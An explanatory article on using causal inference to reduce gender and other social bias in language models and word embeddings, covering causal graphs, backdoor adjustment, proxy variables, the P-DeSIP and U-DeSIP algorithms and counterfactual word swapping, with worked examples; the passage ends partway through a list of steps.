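# Causal interventions to reduce social bias in language models: proxy variables, do-operations and instrumental variables

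## Social bias in language models and the basic tools of causal inference

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It can write stories, summaries and answers to questions by adding one word after another. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people because of a group they belong to. A protected attribute is the group characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that should not affect an output without justification. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias more narrowly, counting a difference only if it also arises from historical and structural inequalities of power. The survey covers harms of representation, such as stereotypes and slurs, and harms of allocation, such as hiring software that perpetuates past inequities.

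Causal inference studies how changing one quantity affects another. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it to social bias in language models. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general plan of tracing the bias to its origin in a diagram of causes, then intervening to remove the unwanted connection. How well this works depends on how accurate the diagram is.

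*Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gives a simple example of social bias in a language model. Apertus-8B-Base, an open model, completed the prompt "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" for women's names such as Lisa and Barbara and for men's names such as Robert and Charles. For the women's names, it gave much of the probability to caring, assisting and teaching jobs, including 17.88% to "nurse". "Doctor" leaned toward the men's names by 59.3% to 40.7%, but "lawyer", perhaps unexpectedly, leaned toward the women's names by 60.2% to 39.8%.

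### How a model acquires its associations

Most current language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts the next word at each position. An algorithm compares each prediction with the word that follows and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the prediction. Nobody labels the text. Any pattern that improves prediction is useful, including which pronouns tend to appear with which jobs.

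Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of texts that developers choose for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, these texts are prompts paired with good answers. Training on them turns a model that could only continue text into one that follows instructions or does a particular job, such as translation.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a sample of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Two related methods don't use a reward model: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which takes its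 scores from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 through these stages. Each checkpoint generated short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, 9,600 narratives in all, from prompts that did not specify the worker's gender. A separate model then classified the main character's gender. Occupation had the largest effect. Compared with an artist, the odds of a female character were 7.40 times as high for a nurse and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Later training kept this pattern but raised the odds of a female character overall. Relative to the pretrained model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 after DPO and 3.14 after RLVR.

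Gadhia and colleagues also searched the fine-tuning texts for the source of the shift. Words for women were only 7.7% more frequent in these texts than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Neither count explains why fine-tuning made female characters more likely.

### Why a difference does not reveal its cause

A common test of bias compares groups. One version in the survey by Gallegos and colleagues requires every neutral word w to be equally likely whichever group the text mentions, that is, P(w | A₁) = P(w | A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are words that refer to the two groups. A failed test shows a disparity but does not identify its cause.

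Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, separate several possible origins of a gap between groups in a model's output. Suppose a model generates profiles of job applicants and gives the women lower salaries. It may use sex directly when it writes the salary. It may have given the women less education a sentence earlier and then matched the salary to the education. Or the women in the sample may differ from the men in some background characteristic, such as age, that affects pay. The gap can be the same size in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Forcing equal salaries on both groups would also remove differences that come through education, which the person requesting the profiles might want to keep.

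*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a second example. Users of an online forum can show a female or a male icon, and posts with the female icon get fewer likes. Readers may be biased against women. But users with the female icon may also write more often about topics such as childbirth, and those topics may get fewer likes whoever writes about them. Topic would then be a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so the two can correlate even if one does not cause the other.

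More data would not settle the question, because a larger sample only makes the correlation more precise. Choosing between rival causal explanations of that correlation still requires an assumption from outside the data. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states the principle that "one cannot substantiate causal claims from associations alone". An experiment can supply the missing knowledge. If a coin flip assigned each forum post its icon, topic would have no influence on the icon. Without an experiment, researchers have to state and defend their assumptions about what causes what.

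### Causal graphs and the do-operation

A causal graph represents such assumptions with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another. Pearl points out that the stronger assumptions are the missing arrows. A missing arrow means there is no direct influence, while an arrow allows an influence of any strength, including none.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each node, which produces the variable from its direct causes and some noise. Take a sentence with a setting Z, a pronoun X and a following word Y, and suppose that the setting influences both the pronoun and the word:

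Z = f₁(U₁)

X = f₂(Z, U₂)

Y = f₃(X, Z, U₃)

The U terms are noise, meaning everything the modeller leaves unexplained. The equations work in one direction only, so changing Z can change X but not the reverse.

The do-operation, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that P(Y | X = x) describes the outcomes observed when X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) describes the outcomes that would be observed after setting X to x. For example, sentences that happen to contain "she" may come mostly from one setting, but replacing the pronoun in every sentence with "she" keeps all settings in their usual proportions.

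Usually nobody has carried out the do-operation, and researchers have only the text as people wrote it. Identification means showing that a causal effect can nevertheless come out of the available data under stated assumptions. The commonest route is backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. It carries correlation without any influence of X on Y. By Pearl's criterion, a set of variables S is sufficient for adjustment if it blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that X itself influences. Then

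P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s)

The formula averages the probability of the outcome within each value of the confounder, weighting each value by how common it is overall. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x) is the same sum with P(S = s | X = x) as the weight. So the correction only replaces the mix of confounder values found alongside x with the mix found in all the data.

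### A worked example

In an invented collection of 1,000 sentences, half are about hospitals and half are about factories. "She" appears in 80% of the hospital sentences and 20% of the factory sentences, and "he" appears in the rest. The word "nurse" follows in 50% of the hospital sentences and 10% of the factory sentences, whichever pronoun is used.

| Setting | Pronoun | Sentences | Followed by "nurse" |
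|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | she | 400 | 200 |
| Hospital | he | 100 | 50 |
| Factory | she | 100 | 10 |
| Factory | he | 400 | 40 |

Of the 500 sentences with "she", 210 continue with "nurse", so P(nurse | she) = 0.42. Of the 500 with "he", 90 do, so P(nurse | he) = 0.18. This collection has a large gender gap by the equal-association test.

Now adjust for the setting. Hospitals and factories each make up half of all sentences, so each gets a weight of 0.5:

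P(nurse | do(she)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

P(nurse | do(he)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

The gap of 0.24 disappears. All of it came from the fact that "she" turns up mostly in hospital sentences.

That conclusion depends on the graph's arrow from setting to pronoun. If the authors instead decided first whether the character was a man or a woman and then chose a workplace to suit, the arrow would run from pronoun to setting. There would be no backdoor path to block, and adjusting for the setting would violate the criterion because the pronoun influences it. The effect of the pronoun would then be the full 0.24. Both graphs fit the table exactly, so only knowledge of how the authors wrote could decide between them.

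Besides the right direction for one arrow, the adjustment requires three conditions, which Feder and colleagues list. Conditional ignorability requires the adjustment to cover every confounder, so if the decade of writing also affects both pronoun and occupation, adjusting for the setting alone is not enough. Positivity requires some sentences with each pronoun in each setting. If every hospital sentence used "she", we could not estimate how often "nurse" follows "he" in a hospital. Consistency requires that the treatment have no hidden versions with different effects. Feder and colleagues note that positivity is a particular worry with real text, because a post may contain phrases that reveal the author's gender almost perfectly, and then it is hard even to imagine changing the gender signal while keeping the rest of the text fixed. If nobody has measured the confounder, researchers can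 sometimes use front-door adjustment, which works through a variable between cause and effect, or an instrumental variable, which changes the cause and affects the outcome only through it.

### Mediators, direct effects and indirect effects

In the second version of the story, the setting is a mediator, a variable that lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Mediators matter here because much of the disagreement about social bias is over which of them are acceptable. In Pearl's example of a lawsuit over hiring, the dispute is about whether sex influences the decision directly, apart from any effect it has through qualifications. The suit doesn't contest the effect of sex on qualifications or the effect of qualifications on hiring.

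The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when one switches X from one value to another, with the mediator set to the same value before and after. The natural direct effect is the change when one switches X but each case keeps the mediator value it would have had without the switch. The natural indirect effect is the change when X stays as it was and the mediator moves to the value it would have taken had X switched.

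If the setting is the mediator in the nurse example, the natural direct effect of changing "he" to "she" is zero, because the pronoun makes no difference within a hospital or within a factory. The natural indirect effect is the change in the probability of "nurse" when the pronoun stays "he" but the share of hospital sentences rises from 20% to 80%. The probability rises from 0.18 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the indirect effect is 0.24, which is the total effect.

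The hiring gap that remains between men and women with equal qualifications may not measure direct discrimination, as Pearl shows. Suppose unrecorded family wealth improves both a person's qualifications and their chance of being hired. If women need more help than men to get the same degree, women with the degree will come from richer families on average than men with it. Comparing only people with the degree then links sex to wealth, and through wealth to hiring, even if employers ignore sex. Setting the mediator, here qualifications, from outside creates no such link.

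A protected attribute can affect a language model's output through a mediator, even when the prompt never mentions the attribute. According to Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. If women use that language more often, their gender affects the reply through their writing style, and deleting every gendered word from the prompt would not prevent this. Whether to block this effect is a value judgement. A variable influenced by the protected attribute is called a proxy variable if people judge its effect on the output unacceptable, and a resolving variable if they judge it acceptable.

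### People, texts and computations

The causal graphs in this literature describe people in a population, how text is written, or the computation inside a model. Gender can be a node in any of these graphs, but intervening on it means something different in each.

The nodes of a population graph are facts about people. Okanović and colleagues draw one for job applicants in which sex and age may influence education, all three may influence employment, and all four may influence salary. Intervening on sex means imagining the same population with that attribute changed, along with whatever follows from the change. No one can run that experiment, so researchers have to estimate its effects from population data and the assumptions in the graph. Feder and colleagues report doubts about whether it is legitimate to treat an attribute such as race as something one can set, and a proposal to use observable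 stand-ins such as names instead.

A text graph shows how a document came to have its wording. In one of Feder and colleagues' examples, the wording of a medical record depends on the diagnosis and on the hospital's writing style. Intervening on the hospital gives the record that the same case would have produced at another hospital. Researchers can approximate this record by rewriting the original, but they have to decide how much to change. When they turn American English into British English, "colors" becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the country influenced the text's content or only its spelling. Changing "he" to "she" raises a similar problem if the next sentence mentions a beard.

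A model graph describes a computation, from the prompt through the network's internal values, called activations, to the output. A researcher can carry out an intervention on this graph by changing a word or overwriting an activation, then running the model again and comparing the results. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has ChatGPT act as a hiring manager and changes only the name on each résumé, to avoid confounding. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) intervenes on activations to find which parts of the network determine the choice of pronoun. The models it covers differ considerably even before any intervention. For "accountant", the most likely pronoun was "he" in Llama-8B, "they" in Llama-70B and "she" in Olmo-7B.

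Experiments on a model are the cleanest of these interventions, but one weakness is the choice of what to change. A first name may suggest age, class or ethnicity as well as sex, so two women's names can produce different answers. "A woman's name" is then not a single treatment, which is the consistency problem again.

A pronoun can have no effect on the next word in the causal graph of the training data and still have one in the causal graph of the model. In the first version of the nurse example, the setting influences the pronoun, and the pronoun has no effect on the next word. If a model is trained on those 1,000 sentences and prompted with the pronoun alone, the pronoun is its only clue to the setting, so the best possible prediction of "nurse" is 0.42 after "she" and 0.18 after "he". Switching the pronoun therefore changes the model's output by 0.24. If the prompt also mentions the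 hospital, the best prediction is 0.50 with either pronoun.

Real models may follow such clues even when the rest of the sentence suggests a different answer. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, report that Llama 3, given "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended", took "he" to be the physician, although a recommendation is normally a reason to hire the person recommended, here the secretary. In the nurse example, developers could stop the model from using the pronoun as a clue by forcing its prediction to 0.30 after both pronouns. The model would then predict its training text less well, since the pronoun did carry information in that text.

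## Removing gender from word embeddings through proxy variables

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. The list is a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and words that people use in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. GloVe, the embedding in most of the experiments below, learns its vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. It is static, meaning that "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence.

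Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction that tracks gender. In *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, Yang and Feng (2019) report that in GloVe, "nurse" leans toward "she" (its cosine with this direction is −0.2146), "colonel" leans toward "he" (0.1830), and "tree" is close to neutral (0.0046). Neither "nurse" nor "colonel" refers to one sex by definition. Software that uses the vectors, such as a program that ranks résumés, can turn these associations into unequal treatment.

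In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a method called hard debiasing, which subtracts from each neutral word's vector its projection on the gender direction. This projection is the part of the vector that points along "he" minus "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the method hides gender information but leaves most of it in place. They grouped the vectors of the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters by distance alone. The clusters matched the words' original lean with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before debiasing.

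Subtracting the projection changes a word's distance to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its distance to anything else. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A résumé classifier could learn to prefer men from words like these without using any gendered words. A better method therefore needs some account of the routes by which gender reaches a neutral word, which the causal graphs provide.

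### Proxy discrimination and unresolved discrimination

The vocabulary for those routes comes from *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017). One of its examples is a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Gender influenced the choice of department, which in turn influenced the admission decision. If people accept gender's influence on the choice of department, then department is a resolving variable.

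A variable shows unresolved discrimination if it is not a resolving variable and a chain of arrows leads from the protected attribute to it without passing through one. Under this definition, every path from the attribute is suspect until someone justifies it, much as discrimination law can excuse a criterion that serves a business necessity.

Proxy discrimination starts from the opposite presumption, that a path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if

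P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

where P inside the brackets is the proxy. Because the do-operation acts on the proxy, the definition avoids the dispute over whether anyone can intervene on sex or race.

Leaving the proxy out of the predictor works only if the proxy influences none of the other inputs. Suppose the language an applicant speaks at home affects their score on a written test. A predictor that uses the score but ignores the language still penalises the applicant for their language. To correct the score, the predictor has to use the language too, with a weight that cancels its influence on the score. Kilbertus and colleagues worked out this weight for linear equations but did no experiments.

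### Half-sibling regression

Yang and Feng describe their method as the first to use causal inference to remove gender from word vectors. In their causal graph, hidden gender information influences both words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and neutral words that have picked up a gender association, such as "nurse". Non-gender meaning influences only the neutral words. The two groups share only one parent, which gives half-sibling regression its name.

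The algorithm predicts each neutral vector from the vectors of 223 male and 223 female words, using ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Whatever the gendered words can predict counts as gender information, and the algorithm subtracts it:

debiased neutral vector = original vector − E[neutral vector | gendered vectors]

Yang and Feng tested the debiased vectors in a system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test contains sentences in which the pronoun fits the stereotype for an occupation, and the same sentences with the pronoun's gender reversed. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, was 76.2 on the first set and 46.0 on the second. With the debiased vectors, it was 63.0 and 61.0. The gap fell from 30.2 points to 2.0, and the average rose from 61.1 to 62.0. Almost half of the narrowing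 came from worse results on the stereotyped sentences, as one would expect if the system had relied on stereotypes and no longer could.

The method assumes that gendered words carry little meaning besides gender, but "bride" and "bridegroom" are also about weddings. If a regression uses "bride" to predict "banquet", the part it subtracts will include some wedding-related meaning. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses differences between paired words, such as "bridegroom" minus "bride", which cancel most of the shared meaning. For the 200 words closest to "wedding", the average dot product with "wedding", a similarity score that also depends on vector length, was 11.22 with the original vectors, 4.34 after using the gendered words themselves and 7.01 after using the differences. Ding and colleagues also object that Yang and Feng's graph has no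 path from gender to the rest of a word's meaning.

### Cancelling the effect of a proxy

Ding and colleagues divide the vocabulary into five sets and treat each as a variable in a causal graph.

| Variable | What it contains | Role |
|---|---|---|
| D | Differences between "pure gender" words, such as "he" minus "she" | Gender |
| P | Differences between other gendered pairs, such as "bridegroom" minus "bride" | Proxy |
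| Z | Adjectives and nouns that correlate with D | Resolving variable |
| Y | The 50,000 most frequent words | The words to debias |
| X | The remaining words | Source of ordinary meaning |

Their first algorithm, P-DeSIP, uses D, P, X and Y. In its graph, D influences P and X, P influences X and Y, and X influences Y. The equations are linear:

P = Dα₀ + e₁

X = Dα₁ + Pα₂ + e₂

Y = Pβ₁ + Xβ₂

The Greek letters are tables of coefficients, and e₁ and e₂ are noise. The do-operation replaces the first equation with P = p′. Substituting the second equation into the third then gives

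Y = p′(β₁ + α₂β₂) + (Dα₁ + e₂)β₂

The bracket after p′ is the total effect of the proxy on the words to be debiased. Its direct part is β₁, and α₂β₂ is the part that travels through X. For Y to have the same distribution whatever value p′ takes, the bracket has to be zero, so β₁ = −α₂β₂. Putting this back into the third equation gives the corrected vectors:

Ŷ = (X − Pα₂)β₂

The values of α₂ and β₂ come from the data, but the algorithm replaces the β₁ that the data would have given. Kilbertus and colleagues had already derived the same cancellation for a general linear predictor.

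As an example with single numbers instead of vectors, let α₁ = 0.6, α₂ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.8, with D = 1 and no noise. Setting P to 1 makes X = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and Y = 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.18. Setting P to 0 makes X = 0.6 and Y = 0.48. The difference in Y is 0.70, of which 0.3 comes directly from P and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 comes through X. If β₁ is −0.4 instead, Y is −0.4 + 0.88 = 0.48 when P = 1 and still 0.48 when P = 0, because the direct effect cancels the effect through X.

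The path from D through X to Y stays open. If D changes from 1 to 0 while P stays the same, the corrected output falls from 0.48 to 0. Ding and colleagues allow this deliberately because, under the definition of proxy discrimination, only paths through the proxy are objectionable. A neutral word can therefore still take on gender from the ordinary vocabulary around it.

D influences both P and X, so it confounds the estimate of α₂. A regression of X on P alone would attribute some of D's influence to the proxy, a mistake that Kilbertus and colleagues warn about. P-DeSIP includes D in the regression, which amounts to a backdoor adjustment. The less completely D records gender, the less confounding this adjustment removes.

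### Why the algorithm adds a residual

The corrected Ŷ is a prediction of common words from other words, so it loses much of what is particular to each word. To restore this, Ding and colleagues regress the original Y on D and keep the residual, the part that D cannot predict. It lies at right angles to every gender difference in D, and they regard it as meaning that has nothing to do with gender. The full algorithm is:

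1. Regress X on D and P to estimate α₂.
2. Regress Y on P and X to estimate β₂.
3. Compute Ŷ = (X − Pα₂)β₂.
4. Compute the residual Y − D(DᵀD)⁻¹DᵀY.
5. Add the results of steps 3 and 4.

Adding the residual has a drawback, which a two-number version of the example shows. Let the first number in each vector stand for gender and the second for weddings, with D = (1, 0) and P = (1, 1). The same coefficients give X = (1.1, 0.5) and Y = (1.18, 0.70). After the correction, Ŷ = (0.48, 0), so the word has lost its connection with weddings. Adding the residual, (0, 0.70), gives (0.48, 0.70) and restores that connection. But this 0.70 is the proxy's total effect, β₁ + α₂β₂, which step 3 had cancelled.

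So under the paper's equations, the final vectors fail Kilbertus and colleagues' test, because changing the wedding part of P would still change the output. The cancellation holds only along the directions in D. This does no harm if everything outside those directions is free of gender, but Gonen and Goldberg's clusters are evidence that much of it isn't. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the residual step is intuitive and needs a more rigorous justification.

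### The version with resolving variables

The second algorithm, U-DeSIP, is for cases without a usable list of proxies. Z takes the place of P in the same graph:

Z = Dγ₀ + ε₁

X = Dγ₁ + Zγ₂ + ε₂

Y = Zθ₁ + Xθ₂

Setting Z to z′ and substituting as before gives

Y = z′(θ₁ + γ₂θ₂) + Dγ₁θ₂ + ε₂θ₂

This time the aim is to stop D from influencing Y except through Z. D appears only in the term Dγ₁θ₂, so setting θ₂ = 0 removes it. The corrected vectors are then Ŷ = Zθ₁. The algorithm regresses Y on Z and X, discards the coefficients for X, computes Zθ₁ and adds the same residual as P-DeSIP.

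Removing X cuts more than necessary, because it also removes the path from D through Z and X to Y, which is supposed to be acceptable since it runs through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues had already described this problem and a solution. If a predictor can use the protected attribute itself, it can include an extra term that cancels only the unwanted influence, here D with the coefficient −γ₁θ₂. Ding and colleagues have D available but did not use this option.

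### Results on GloVe vectors

Ding and colleagues tested both algorithms on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on English Wikipedia, covering 322,636 words. The table compares their results with those of two earlier methods. Lower is better in every row except the two for SemBias.

| Test | Original GloVe | Hard debiasing | Half-sibling regression | P-DeSIP | U-DeSIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
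| Average projection on "he" minus "she" | 0.0375 | 0.0007 | 0.0218 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| SemBias, all 440 items | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.909 |
| SemBias, 40 held-out items | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.100 | 0.975 | 0.500 |
| Clustering accuracy | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Original lean of occupations vs. male neighbours (correlation) | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
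| Career–family association (effect size) | 1.905 | 1.688 | 1.555 | 1.459 | 1.462 |

Both new algorithms reduce the projection by about 90%. The test direction, "he" minus "she", is one of the differences in D, so the test measures something close to what the algorithms are designed to remove.

Each SemBias item has four word pairs, and the task is to pick the one that is gendered by definition, such as waiter and waitress, over a stereotyped pair, such as doctor and nurse, and two unrelated pairs. It therefore tests whether a method keeps legitimate gender information while removing stereotypes. P-DeSIP raised the number of correct answers on the held-out items from 23 to 39, a large improvement but on only 40 items. U-DeSIP got 20, fewer than the untreated vectors. Half-sibling regression got 4, well below the 10 expected from guessing.

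Gonen and Goldberg's tests are harder to pass. Accuracy falls to 0.79 for clustering and 0.855 for classification, but chance is 0.5 for both, so much of the gender information remains. The classifier still labels about 3,420 of the 4,000 test words correctly. Hard debiasing, which uses no causal graph, had already reduced clustering accuracy to 0.805. On the test with occupations, half-sibling regression does slightly better than either new algorithm.

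The last row comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether men's names are closer than women's names to one set of words and further from another. For career words such as "salary" and family words such as "wedding", the association remained strong and statistically significant after P-DeSIP (p = 0.001). It vanished for science and art words, where the effect size fell from 0.987 to 0.019. A third test, with pleasant and unpleasant words, was not significant even for the original vectors. Among the methods compared, only a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch to isolate gender showed no significant career–family association (p = 0.074). Gonen and Goldberg measured p = 0.000077 for that version, so this result may depend on details of the set-up.

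*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) offers a likely reason why the association with careers survives. Kresin et al. computed the main directions along which gendered word pairs differ and removed them one by one from three static embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText). The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation between the pairs, and removing it brought the projection close to zero. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, because the association was spread over many dimensions. Removing more directions also damaged the vectors, as words lost their neighbours. P-DeSIP's residual preserves everything outside the directions in D, including any association outside them.

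The two algorithms have almost the same scores except on SemBias, although one cancels a proxy and the other discards X altogether. Both use the residual, which is an ordinary projection and requires no causal graph. This suggests that the residual accounts for much of the improvement, and that the causal correction adds less than the comparison with older methods implies. Running the residual alone would show whether this is right, but Ding and colleagues report no such test.

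The P-DeSIP vectors remained useful. They scored higher than the original GloVe on seven of eight tests that compare word similarity with human ratings. Putting them into a part-of-speech tagger trained on the original vectors lowered its F1 score by 0.013, compared with 0.067 for half-sibling regression. The researchers did not measure bias in any system that uses the vectors, so Yang and Feng's WinoBias result is still the better evidence that changing the vectors can change how software treats people of different sexes.

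### Whether the assumptions hold

The main weakness is the causal graph's use of arrows between word vectors. GloVe fits all its vectors together and does not compute one word's vector from another's finished vector. Overwriting the vector for "bride" after training would therefore have no effect on the vector for "wedding". Removing sentences about brides from the training text would change the vector for "wedding", but Ding and colleagues do not test whether α₂ predicts that change. Their graph describes neither how people wrote the text nor how a program computed the vectors, so the coefficients are better read as summaries of which vectors resemble each other.

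In most regressions each row is a separate case, such as a person, but here each row is one of the embedding's 300 coordinates and each column is a word. The coordinates are not a sample from a population, so it is unclear what it means for Y to have the same distribution under every value of P. There are also far more words than rows, and when predictors outnumber rows, many different sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly. To deal with this, Ding and colleagues drop words in X that do not correlate strongly with any word in Y, then use partial least squares to compress the remaining predictors into a few combinations, and the estimates depend on both choices.

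The paper acknowledges that its linearity is a limitation. If "aggressive" has a different tone when people use it to describe women, subtracting a fixed multiple of a gender vector will not capture the difference. Other work on removing concepts from vectors has the same difficulty. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after a linear method has erased it. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear.

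The main text of Ding and colleagues' paper mentions 11 hand-picked pairs of pure gender words, while the appendix lists 20. Some pairs in the longer list differ in more than gender. "Mr" and "mrs" also differ in what they imply about marriage, and "father" and "mother" also differ in what people tend to write about parents. Any gender information missing from D also weakens the backdoor adjustment. Ding and colleagues expect the method to extend to race and class, though they warn that choosing the variables may take considerable work. English, for example, has few word pairs that differ only in race.

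The choice of resolving words is the hardest to defend. A resolving variable should be one whose gender influence people accept, but U-DeSIP selects adjectives and nouns by how strongly they correlate with gender. The strength of that correlation has no bearing on whether the influence is acceptable. In the embedding that Gonen and Goldberg examined, the most gendered words included "sassy" and "burly", and a rule based on correlation could admit words like these as legitimate. The U-DeSIP paper calls the selection "rather heuristic". It justifies the arrow from Z to X by claiming that all English adjectives have an adverb form. This is untrue of "tall", and it would not establish a causal influence even if it were true.

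### From static vectors to current models

No one appears to have applied P-DeSIP or U-DeSIP to a current language model. Yang and Feng said half-sibling regression in its original form suited only static embeddings, and they hoped to extend it. The obstacle is that a modern model recalculates a word's vector at every layer from the words around it, so there is no single vector for "nurse" to correct. In a sentence about a nurse and his wife, the vector should also encode gender.

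Research on such models has continued as concept erasure, which tries to remove a chosen concept from a model's internal vectors while keeping the other information. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, train a classifier to detect the concept and then adjust the vectors in steps to remove it. They confine each adjustment to the region where vectors from natural inputs lie, to lose less of the other information. Across 119 settings in text and images, including 13 language models, their best version achieved the strongest results so far for nonlinear erasure. The method does not distinguish proxies from resolving variables, so it would remove influences that people accept along with those they don't.

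## Swapping and masking words so that group terms stop affecting the result

Developers can change a model's training text instead of correcting its vectors. The simplest change is to swap group words. "He hasn't lost his touch" becomes "she hasn't lost her touch", and the model trains on both sentences with the same label. Two texts that differ only in the group they mention form a counterfactual pair. If gender doesn't affect the correct answer, the model should give the same answer to both.

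A related technique hides one word at a time and has another model fill the gap. The change in the output, for example in a toxicity score, shows how much the hidden word contributed. Both techniques assume that group words should not affect the correct result.

### Bias that returns after fine-tuning

In *Causal-Debias*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of fine-tuning a pretrained model after removing bias from it. They used BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, models that predict hidden words from the words on both sides and that developers usually fine-tune as classifiers. The three tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). They measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts words into simple sentences and compares associations as WEAT does.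 A score of 0 means no difference between the groups.

Fine-tuning BERT after each of seven earlier debiasing methods raised the gender score in 16 of the 21 combinations of method and task. With Auto-Debias, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.38 on SST-2, 0.32 on CoLA and 0.24 on QNLI. Untreated BERT started at 0.35 and ended at 0.29, 0.18 and 0.37 on the same tasks, so the debiased model ended up more biased than untreated BERT on SST-2 and CoLA.

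Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The earlier methods may have hidden the bias without removing it, as Gonen and Goldberg found for word embeddings, or the task data may contain stereotypes of their own. Stereotypes in the task data alone do not explain the result, because the untreated models learned from the same data and their bias scores fell in eight of nine cases. Bias also does not always return after fine-tuning. When ALBERT and RoBERTa had been treated with Context-Debias, fine-tuning lowered their bias scores on all three tasks, although their accuracy on SST-2 was only 77.3% and 80.3%, compared with more than 92% for the untreated models.

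*Debiasing Intrinsic Bias and Application Bias Jointly via Invariant Risk Minimization* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a short account of the same approach. It distinguishes intrinsic bias, which is in the pretrained model, from application bias, which appears in the fine-tuned one, and addresses both by debiasing during fine-tuning.

### Causal and non-causal parts of a sentence

The causal graph in Causal-Debias has four variables. X is the sentence and Y is its correct label. C, the causal factor, is the part of the sentence that determines the label, such as "good" or "bad" in a review. N, the non-causal factor, is the rest, including words such as "he" and "she". The arrows are:

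C → X ← N

C → Y

A dashed line between C and N means they can be correlated. N has no arrow to Y, but it can still predict Y through the backdoor path N ← C → Y.

Suppose 100 reviews say "he" and 70 of them are positive, while 100 say "she" and 40 are positive. A classifier can improve its predictions by treating "he" as evidence of a positive review. If we add a copy of each review with the pronoun swapped and the label unchanged, each pronoun appears in 200 reviews, 110 of them positive, so the pronoun no longer predicts the label. The swap carries out do(N = n) on the text.

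This works if N has no influence on Y. But an appendix to the paper also allows an arrow from N to C, in which case gender affects the label through C. For example, reviewers might use warmer adjectives for actors than for actresses who perform equally well. Swapping the pronouns does not change the adjectives, so a classifier trained on the pairs would still give the actresses' reviews lower scores. Those scores would correctly reflect the reviewers' opinions. Whether the classifier should reproduce those opinions is a question about proxy and resolving variables, which this graph does not represent.

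### Swapped sentences and retrieved sentences

Causal-Debias prepares its training data as follows:

1. Find the task sentences that contain a group word, such as "she", or a word that often attracts stereotypes, such as "nurse".
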